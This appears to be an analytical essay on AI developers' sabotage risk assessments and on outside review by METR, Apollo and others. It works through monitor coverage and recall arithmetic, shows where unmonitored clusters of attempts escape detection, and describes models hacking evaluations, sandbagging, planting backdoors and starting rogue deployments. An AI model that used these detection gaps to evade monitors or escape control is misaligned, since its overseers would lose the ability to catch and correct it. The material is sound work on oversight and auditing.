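- Its abilities fitted a gradual trend. To be faking, models would have had to jump quickly from real unreliability to being both reliable and willing to hide it.

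These are good reasons, but they don't all apply to covert skills. The second is reversed, because a model that seems bad at deception gains trust and access. The third is weaker for recent models. thezvi thinks the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview equaled several ordinary releases, and Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale as a limitation of the August argument. UK AISI's findings on monitorability are also a reason to retest Claim 1 with every new model.

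Transcripts can be ambiguous even when a model hides nothing. Rep. Casar's office had asked Anthropic for evidence that didn't come from transcripts. It cited Mythos 5's attack on the software registry. The model correctly reasoned that publishing its package would be a real attack if its environment were real, then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Someone who read only the last part of that reasoning might think the attack was an honest mistake.

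Claim 1 is probably still true of Mythos 5 and Model 2 in most settings, and thezvi agrees but doubts the particular evidence. It would be better to support the claim with more than the models' poor results. A developer can measure how much its monitors' recall falls when they can't read the model's reasoning, and can have skilled people attack the monitors, as METR's researcher did. These tests don't depend on the model showing its full ability.

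### Claim 5.1, link by link

Claim 5 has four parts. Claim 5.1 is about reversible harm from models used inside Anthropic, apart from diffuse sandbagging. The others cover sandbagging (5.2), irreversible harm (5.3) and use outside the company (5.4). Claim 5.1 is a chain of four steps:

1. A model that tries to cause harm will probably try many times.
2. Many of the attempts will happen where a monitor can see them.
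3. Anthropic will probably detect at least one.
4. Once it has detected one, it will probably mitigate the harm.

Even if every step is likely to hold, the whole chain may not be. If each step has an 80% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all four hold only 41% of the time. For the chain to reach 80%, each step needs about 95%. This calculation is slightly too harsh on Anthropic, which could also catch a model on its only attempt, but it shows why each step needs its own evidence.

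The argument for the repeated-attempts step is weak for rare failures, as the arithmetic behind Anthropic's April version shows. It is stronger for pathways that require many acts, such as tampering with a series of experiments.

Whether a monitor can see a sabotage attempt depends on where the model would make it, so a company-wide coverage figure isn't enough. If an attempt needs access to a training cluster, the relevant figure is the monitoring coverage of agents on that cluster.

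To estimate the chance of at least one detection, the developer should use the share of attacks that reach a person, not the share that a monitor flags. Based on the August figures, thezvi reports that Anthropic's second stage of filtering reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but also discarded most of the correct flags in two cases.

thezvi has another objection to this step. Models already do many slightly misaligned things that staff notice and tolerate. A sabotage attempt might not look different enough for anyone to treat it as a warning, so a reviewer could read the right transcript and still do nothing.

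**Mitigation.** Detecting one sabotage attempt doesn't undo the others. In the backdoor example, if the model plants ten backdoors, staff will almost certainly catch at least one, but there is an 86% chance that they miss at least one, and on average they will miss about two. After catching one, the company has to realise that there may be more and search for them.

Anthropic says it believes such mitigation "should be possible" for its own backdoor pathway and that it would invest what was needed. thezvi would rather see an advance commitment that describes the work and the event that would trigger it. Such a commitment would also be easier to test. For example, staff could plant ten harmless flaws, reveal one to the security team, and count how many of the other nine the team finds.

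### How far repetition helps

Suppose monitors cover 10% of activity and have 50% recall. They catch a single attempt 5% of the time:

0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05

If a model makes *n* independent attempts, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^*n*

This gives about a 51% chance of detection after 14 attempts and 90% after 45, so even a poor monitoring system should eventually catch a persistent model. Better coverage would catch it much sooner. If monitors covered 50% of activity with the same recall, the chance of detection would reach 90% after 8 attempts instead of 45.

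However, the formula assumes that each attempt has an independent, random chance of happening somewhere monitored, and that the monitor has an independent chance of recognising it each time. The table shows the results without these assumptions.

| Situation, with 10% coverage and 50% recall | Chance of catching at least one attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 attempt | 5% |
| 14 independent attempts | 51% |
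| 45 independent attempts | 90% |
| 45 attempts spread at random, where the monitor recognises either all attacks of this kind or none, with equal chances | About 50% |
| 45 attempts in one place, chosen at random | About 10% |
| 45 attempts in one unmonitored place | 0% |

If a model makes every sabotage attempt in the same place, repeated attempts hardly raise the chance of catching it, because detection depends on whether that place is monitored. An agent's ordinary job may keep it in one tool for its whole deployment, so all its attempts would be there even if it didn't choose the place cleverly.

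Repeated attempts don't help detection either if one attempt is enough to cause the harm. A model that needs only one successful attempt to leak a document has a 95% chance of going unnoticed. If the harm takes three attempts, the chance of catching the model by the third is only 14%. Anthropic therefore needs a separate argument for irreversible harm.

The argument in Claim 5.3 focuses on escape and rogue internal deployment. Anthropic expects to detect either and limit the damage. thezvi isn't convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop future models from escaping, and sees no reason to assume that an escaped copy of Model 2 would do little harm. For this pathway, the argument should rely mostly on the limits on outgoing data, since they don't depend on anyone noticing an attempt.

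Anthropic's hacking incidents nearly fit the bottom row of the table. Anthropic says that all four happened in evaluations built by the same partner, and that it noticed none of them at the time. thezvi has questioned Anthropic's assurance that it would notice its models misbehaving.

The incidents don't disprove Claim 5.1, which is about internal use, where Anthropic monitors much more than it did in those evaluations. But they do show that a model's attempts can cluster where nobody is watching, even if the model has no plan to avoid being seen. A developer can account for this by calculating the result separately for each setting and reporting the worst result alongside the average.

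### Harm outside the list

The argument so far covers only harm through the eight pathways. The assessment still has to establish Claim 7, that considering these eight is enough, and no amount of monitoring data can establish that.

The August report contains an example of an incomplete list for a different risk. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's February report had not considered that dangerous biological information could get out through the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. After finding the gap in its filters there, the company raised its February risk rating for chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The mistake was omitting those platforms, and the February argument may have been sound for the places it did cover.

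thezvi also objects to limiting the analysis to intentional harm. In OpenAI's Hugging Face breach, much of the damage was incidental, including damage to the training process itself. That could affect safety research as badly as deliberate tampering, but it doesn't fit neatly into a list of things a model might do on purpose.

Anthropic's list is still useful, because the controls that stop a deliberate act will often stop a careless one too. The developer can also add a line under each pathway for incidental harm. For targeted sabotage of research, the developer would ask how an agent could spoil an important result by accident and whether anyone would notice. The permissions and monitors to check are mostly the same ones as for deliberate sabotage.

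Claim 8 deals with people or models that create misalignment on purpose, for example by poisoning training data. Anthropic argues that it would be difficult to hide a capable backdoor from its current checks, and that few people with the opportunity would want to cause a catastrophe. thezvi replies that someone might introduce a flaw for a smaller purpose and get a much worse result than they intended. This seems right, so the lack of a motive for catastrophe is only partly reassuring.

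### From "very low" to "low"

| Date | Models | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | All its models | Very low |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Low |

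Anthropic has kept its rating at "low" since August. In its September system card, it again attributed the rating to its increased uncertainty after the disclosures about its models' behaviour in hacking tests.

It may seem odd that Anthropic thought its August arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" anyway. The two can be consistent, because a small chance that an argument is wrong can account for most of the risk. Suppose a developer's argument gives a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, and the developer is 90% sure that the argument is sound. If the argument is unsound, the chance is 2%. The overall figure is then almost three times what the argument gives:

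(0.90 × 0.1%) + (0.10 × 2%) = 0.29%

The hacking incidents weren't sabotage on any of the eight pathways, but they surprised the company, so it should be less sure of its other conclusions about its models.

thezvi gives a simpler reason why the overall rating could not be "very low". Claim 8 rates the risk from engineered misalignment as "low", and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. thezvi is inclined to call the overall risk "medium".

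### What the ratings mean

None of these words corresponds to an agreed probability. thezvi doesn't think the ratings have a strict definition either, so he expects the conclusion to depend partly on impressions.

The summary of the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 originally rated the alignment risk as "low". On 25 June 2026, Anthropic changed this to "very low" to match a later section. The original rating was only an editing mistake, but readers couldn't have used the evidence to work out which rating was wrong.

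In April, Anthropic called the risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". If "very low" means anything under 1%, the risk could have risen from 0.01% to 0.9% without changing the rating. The comparison with previous models is therefore more informative than the rating.

Anthropic is right not to publish a precise number it doesn't believe, but it could publish something useful without its staff agreeing on one number. If ten people who know the evidence privately gave estimates between 0.02% and 3%, the company could publish that range and explain the main reason for the disagreement. It could also define each risk term by a range, such as 0.1% to 1% for "low", and say whether the figure covers a year or a model's whole period of use. The numbers would still be judgements, but outsiders could see whether a change in the term reflected a change in the company's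 estimate.

### When a claim lapses

A safety claim depends on facts that change, so it should include the conditions under which it stops applying. The pilot included these conditions in its table of load-bearing claims. Anthropic also left out most of the evidence from Opus 4's public use, so that the argument could apply to a later model without that evidence.

The table worked as intended, excluding Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but not Opus 4.1. The two excluded models' evaluation awareness became known late in the outside review, before the pilot was published. Without such a list, a developer might easily have argued that the new models were similar enough for the existing argument to cover them. Finding that an argument has lapsed doesn't supply a new one, so someone also has to decide what happens to the models it no longer covers.

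For the invented company and its backdoors, the list might look like this:

| Load-bearing claim | Event that ends it |
|---|---|
| Reviewers stop most planted flaws | They stop fewer than 70% in a repeat test |
| Monitors read 20% of the relevant actions | Coverage falls below 15%, or staff find an unlisted agent that can change production code |
| The model usually reveals its plans | Monitors catch much less from a new model, or from this one after further training |
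| The model doesn't plant backdoors | Staff confirm one deliberate backdoor |

Each event needs a person who checks for it and a date for the next check. A vague trigger, such as "a significant increase in capability", is almost useless, because staff will have to interpret it just when a release is waiting.

A safety claim that relies on another claim should also be reviewed when that other claim changes. On 24 July 2026, Anthropic assessed Opus 5 by comparing it with Fable 5, which it had rated as posing very low risk. Opus 5 was not more capable overall and showed no new concerning tendencies. Three weeks later, Anthropic raised its risk rating for Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5. The comparison may have been sound, but it could no longer support a rating of "very low" for Opus 5. A developer should keep a list of which assessments rely on which others, so that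 it can correct all of them when one changes.

### Two versions of the same claim

The invented company could describe its findings about backdoors like this:

> Our models cannot sabotage our code. We monitor 98% of their activity, our monitor catches 90% of attacks, and we have never had an incident.

The findings do not support the word "cannot". The 98% and 90% figures could both be accurate, since the first might refer to the main coding tool and the second to a set of simple attacks. But monitors read only a fifth of the actions that matter here and catch only half of the subtle attacks among them. The statement "We have never had an incident" also omits how likely the company was to notice one.

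A better version is longer and less comforting:

> Between 1 August and 31 October 2026, model X probably planted no more than one backdoor in our production code, and we found none. This assumes that a real backdoor would be about as easy to catch as the 20 flaws we planted, and that the model can't hide its plans much better than it did in our tests. A single backdoor would have about an 18% chance of getting past our reviewers and monitors. The claim doesn't cover experimental agents, whose code often skips review. It expires on 31 January 2027, or earlier if any event on our list occurs.

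Readers can challenge specific figures in this version. The weakest is the reviewers' catch rate, which was measured on only 20 planted flaws, so the true rate could plausibly be as low as 56%. In that case, about 40% of backdoors would get through, and the claim would have to change from "no more than one" to "no more than three". Planting another 80 flaws would narrow the range considerably.

The better version also makes no claim about catastrophe. An undetected backdoor would lead to catastrophe only if a later model or a person found it, used it for something serious, and got past the remaining defences. The company can argue that this is unlikely, but it should do so separately, because it has measured its code review but none of those later steps.

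## Having outsiders check the assessment

All the evidence for the invented company's claim comes from the company itself. Its staff planted the flaws, counted how many the reviewers stopped, and chose how to describe the result. They may have made mistakes, and they have reasons to hope that the risk is low. An outsider with access to the right evidence can help with both problems.

Outside evaluators have mostly tested models, often shortly before release. For example, METR (2026) had ten business days of remote access to Claude Mythos 5.1, along with scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one member of staff. This was a reasonable way to judge what the model could do, which was the evaluation's purpose, but it would be a poor way to check whether staff read alerts on weekends. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external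 testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

### Three levels of access

Suppose a reviewer wants to test the claim that monitors read 20% of the actions that could change production code.

| Access | How the reviewer can test the 20% | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
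| Reading the report | Check that the figure fits the others and supports the conclusion | The figure itself may be wrong |
| Reading unredacted evidence and questioning staff | Ask how staff counted, and compare their answers with internal documents | The company chooses the documents, and staff may share a mistaken belief |
| Working inside the company | Draw a sample from the server records and look for each action in the monitor's log | The reviewer may lack time, or access to a particular system |

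To check a whole sabotage assessment, a reviewer also needs the current permission settings, the raw results of tests with planted attacks, and a sample of dismissed alerts. They need to talk to the people who use the tools and answer the alerts. Ideally the reviewer would also run their own tests, since a company that plants its own 20 flaws may pick ones its code reviewers are good at spotting.

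### METR's review of the pilot

METR's second-level review of the pilot began on 20 August 2025 and finished with the draft of 26 October. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025) lists the private material METR used, including the unredacted report, sample data from Anthropic's alignment tests, and the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 had not reached a higher threshold for autonomy.

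METR also wrote down the assumptions that its own judgement would depend on and asked Anthropic to confirm each one. This "assurance checklist" had about a dozen items, including these:

- Anthropic did not train the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous capability.
- The model doesn't do large amounts of reasoning between the words it writes.
- Training did not directly penalise the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning.
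- Nobody saw the model deliberately do badly on tests during training.

METR can't publish the answers. It asked Anthropic to let employees read them, since employees who knew an answer was wrong could then object. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers, but by publication METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. The method is good, but one interview is very weak evidence.

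The checklist did lead to the correction mentioned earlier about training pressure on Opus 4's written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. It looked again only when METR asked for details, and then revised parts of the report.

METR could not check everything it received. For instance, Anthropic explained how it had estimated the growth in computing power between models, but METR had no direct way to verify the estimates.

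METR rated 16 of the pilot's claims. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two, which were that Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that it is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. It also agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was very low. It had nine minor criticisms and three significant ones, none serious enough to threaten that conclusion:

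- Opus 4 might pursue a bad goal without ever writing it down.
- Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests without visibly reasoning about them, so Anthropic's tests of its tendencies could be less reliable than the company claimed.
- Anthropic didn't explain how it had judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data. The difficulty depends on the company's precautions, and METR thought that with no precautions at all, even the models of the time might manage it.

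Some of METR's minor criticisms are also useful to anyone writing an assessment. Anthropic had focused on how far a model could delay or spoil particular experiments, and METR pointed out that a model could also steer a safety team in the wrong direction. METR also rejected one of Anthropic's reasons for believing that Opus 4's mistakes were genuine, which was that faking them would reduce the model's access. A scheming model might accept less access for a while to hide how quickly models were improving.

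Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on whether its redactions were limited, well justified, fair to the public and relevant to any of METR's disagreements. METR found them small and reasonable. Only two affected its judgement of the claims: an estimate of the growth in computing power, and some details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic described these two omissions in the public version, so readers know where they have to rely on METR's judgement.

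Anthropic also published an internal review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, according to the pilot page by Bowman and colleagues. It came from the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team. Internal reviewers know which documents exist and whom to ask, but they work for the company whose claim they are checking. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of the review. This is probably the best use for an internal review, because it gives outsiders a list of doubts from people who know the systems.

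### The reviews of 2026

METR had similar access for the Opus 4.6 report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) drew on five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of another internal stress-testing review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its main criticism was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results of Anthropic's alignment tests. It had raised this problem in its review of the pilot too, but a reviewer can identify such a weakness even when nobody knows how to remove it. The tests had also missed some minor misbehaviour, so METR suspected there was more of the same kind that nobody had found.

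METR published its reviews of both versions of the Opus 4.6 report and explained the differences. It recommends the first review to readers because that one covers the report as METR originally received it. Other reviewers should also publish their reviews of each version and explain the differences. An earlier draft of METR's pilot review had 17 minor and six significant criticisms, but readers of the final version can't see most of what Anthropic fixed in response.

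Reviewers had less access for the August 2026 misalignment section than for either of these. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger cited earlier as thezvi, writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. METR's agreement here is weaker evidence than its agreement with the pilot, even though by August the models were much more capable and Anthropic's own rating was higher.

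### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026, METR published the Frontier Risk Report, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The companies also supplied private information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly AI was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which private information could be made public, and METR then wrote the public report. METR assessed companies rather than particular models, so it can repeat the exercise at regular intervals without waiting for a model release.

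The subject is narrower than sabotage. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence like a detective:

- **Means:** what harmful actions could the agents take?
- **Motive:** might they attempt any?
- **Opportunity:** could an attempt succeed, given the company's safeguards?

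*Landmark new METR report*, an explainer from 80,000 Hours, discusses motive in terms of models grabbing more computing power. Its discussion of opportunity covers jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's restrictions) and "YOLO mode" (letting an agent act without asking for approval).

METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make those deployments highly robust against the companies' attempts to find and shut them down. METR expected this robustness to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

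This is compatible with Anthropic's "very low" rating from the same period, since a small rogue deployment that staff soon find is far less serious than a catastrophe. But it undermines any argument that models couldn't start a rogue deployment.

METR acknowledges that any company could have withdrawn from the exercise without the public finding out, until it approved the use of its private information. Companies could also remove or anonymise details about themselves, and METR mentioned this only if it considered a redaction highly relevant to its conclusions. METR avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because it depends on good relationships with developers. One reader commented that METR needs these relationships more than the companies need its evaluations.

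The companies had no right to approve the final report, which was an improvement on some earlier arrangements. But readers can't tell from the report which company has the worst monitoring, and that would be one of the most useful things to know.

### Working inside the company

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. Charnock and colleagues, writing for GovAI in September 2026, note that nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and meat inspectors already work on site. They expect evaluators at AI developers to find more this way because they can follow up on anything odd immediately, and sensitive material doesn't have to leave the building.

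METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, testing Anthropic's agent monitoring for three weeks. It found weaknesses, some of which have since been fixed, but they did not severely undermine the main claims of the Opus 4.6 report.

The second followed the Hugging Face breach. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August, investigating what the agents had done. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was also too much material to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Working on site doesn't help much if reviewers can't examine the important system, or if they have only a week to understand an incident on that scale.

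Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend a much stronger version. In their proposal:

- Evaluators examine at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the alignment of the models.
- They see whatever employees doing similar work can see. If the developer refuses a request, it has to give them its reasons.
- They work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter.
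- The developer can redact sensitive information but can't remove findings because they are unflattering.
- A named senior employee answers for the response, and unresolved concerns go to the board or a similar body.

An outside evaluator who finds that no one is reading an alert channel can't make anyone read it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on real decisions.

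Apollo's approach is to take specific safety claims by a developer and try to prove or disprove them. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose six claims about monitoring. The first three concern the monitors themselves:

1. Coverage: monitors run everywhere the company uses its models internally.
2. Capability: monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment if one occurred.
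3. Trust: the monitors are trusted.

The proposal also covers whether the company would disclose such an incident appropriately. It excludes sandboxes and blocking controls by design, so a sabotage assessment would need further claims about those.

Claims this strict are easy to test, since a single counterexample disproves them. The coverage claim would have been false at Anthropic in August 2026, when after-the-fact monitoring didn't cover every employee. The company could then narrow the claim and list the exceptions, which would be much more useful to readers than saying it monitors "most" activity.

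Evaluators who only check a developer's claims can miss problems in areas the developer made no claims about. Nobody at Anthropic seems to have claimed that its partners' test environments had good monitoring, so an evaluator working from a list of claims might not have examined them. Evaluators also need time to look for problems outside the list.

Both main developers in this report now have such teams. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools. In November, OpenAI agreed to a four-month pilot with six people from Apollo. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the team will study whether training encourages models to subvert oversight, whether tests can elicit this behavior, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo's access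 is limited, but OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can explain the limits publicly.

### Who controls the text

| Engagement | What the company could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the pilot, October 2025 | Check the text before publication, under a confidentiality agreement | Anthropic made no changes |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Withhold private details, or leave silently before approving any | METR left out some supporting details |
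| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Review and edit METR's draft | METR signed off on the final text |
| Review of the August misalignment section, October 2026 | Veto publication, or redact any part | Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after its comments |

Anthropic deserves credit for its restraint with its veto, but a reviewer who knows that the company could block publication may still soften a criticism in advance, and readers have no way to tell.

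METR's new team at Anthropic has better terms. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company can't veto the team's conclusions. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

Those redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR saw a great deal of private data for the study and gives its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

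Giving outside reviewers deeper access doesn't necessarily give the public more to examine. Ajeya Cotra thinks this is currently a serious problem. Financial auditors can apply settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra worries that talk of "auditing" is premature and argues that better standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgements.

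Cotra is right about the judgements, but publishing everything would be a mistake. A list of unmonitored tools would help an attacker, and might help a model that read it. Test methods, catch rates and the number of planted attacks are much less sensitive, and other researchers would need them to find an error.

### How independent the reviewers are

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. METR's evaluation of Mythos 5.1 was unpaid. These are sensible precautions against a financial conflict, but evaluators also depend on developers for access.

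Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that the company couldn't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside.

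The complaint about authority is correct. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks, unlike AI companies, can't send their supervisors away. The social ties are also a conflict of interest. An assessment would be more convincing if a second organisation with fewer ties repeated some of the tests. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which could help.

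METR has published conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR wrote of the February 2026 report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." On the August version, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

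Preparing for a review can also reveal problems, as it did with the fourth hacking incident at Anthropic. Outsiders like these are useful to a company that wants to find its mistakes, but they would be a weak check on a company trying to hide them.

### Secrecy, time and staff

Each outside reviewer adds another way for secrets to leak. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for public AI models in March 2026 and used a substantial amount of its credits. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. Working on-site reduces this risk because files can stay on the developer's machines, but reviewers will also see more secrets by chance. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting reviewers, limiting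 what they can take away, and making them wait before they join a competitor.

Reviews also take up the time of the staff who know the systems best. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact at the company would reduce the work, much of which the developer should be doing anyway. If no one can quickly produce a list of agents' accounts for an outsider, the company's own security team probably doesn't have one either.

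The shortage of reviewers is harder to fix. Suppose six evaluators each read 100 randomly chosen dismissed alerts in a week and find that staff dismissed all 600 correctly. They can then be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.5%, but with 100,000 alerts a week, almost 500 could still be wrongly dismissed. A small team will learn more by planting attacks and following them through the system than by reading ordinary records.

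### What laws and commitments require

Illinois has gone further than other US states. Its law SB 315 requires large frontier developers to get an independent third-party audit every year, starting in 2028 according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audit covers compliance with the law, which is narrower than checking a sabotage claim. An auditor might confirm that a developer has published the required safety framework without testing whether the developer's monitors work.

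In the European Union, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators carry out model evaluations. These evaluations mainly help to check claims about a model's abilities and tendencies, and they don't require anyone to check the company's on-call schedule.

In September 2026, American developers also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that includes working with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before there are standards to audit against.

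The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have separately promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. A later chief executive could drop these promises.

For now, most of an auditor's power will come from the contract. It should give the auditor access to the server records and the monitors' logs, permission to plant attacks without warning the people who handle alerts, and the right to tell the public about any request the company refused.
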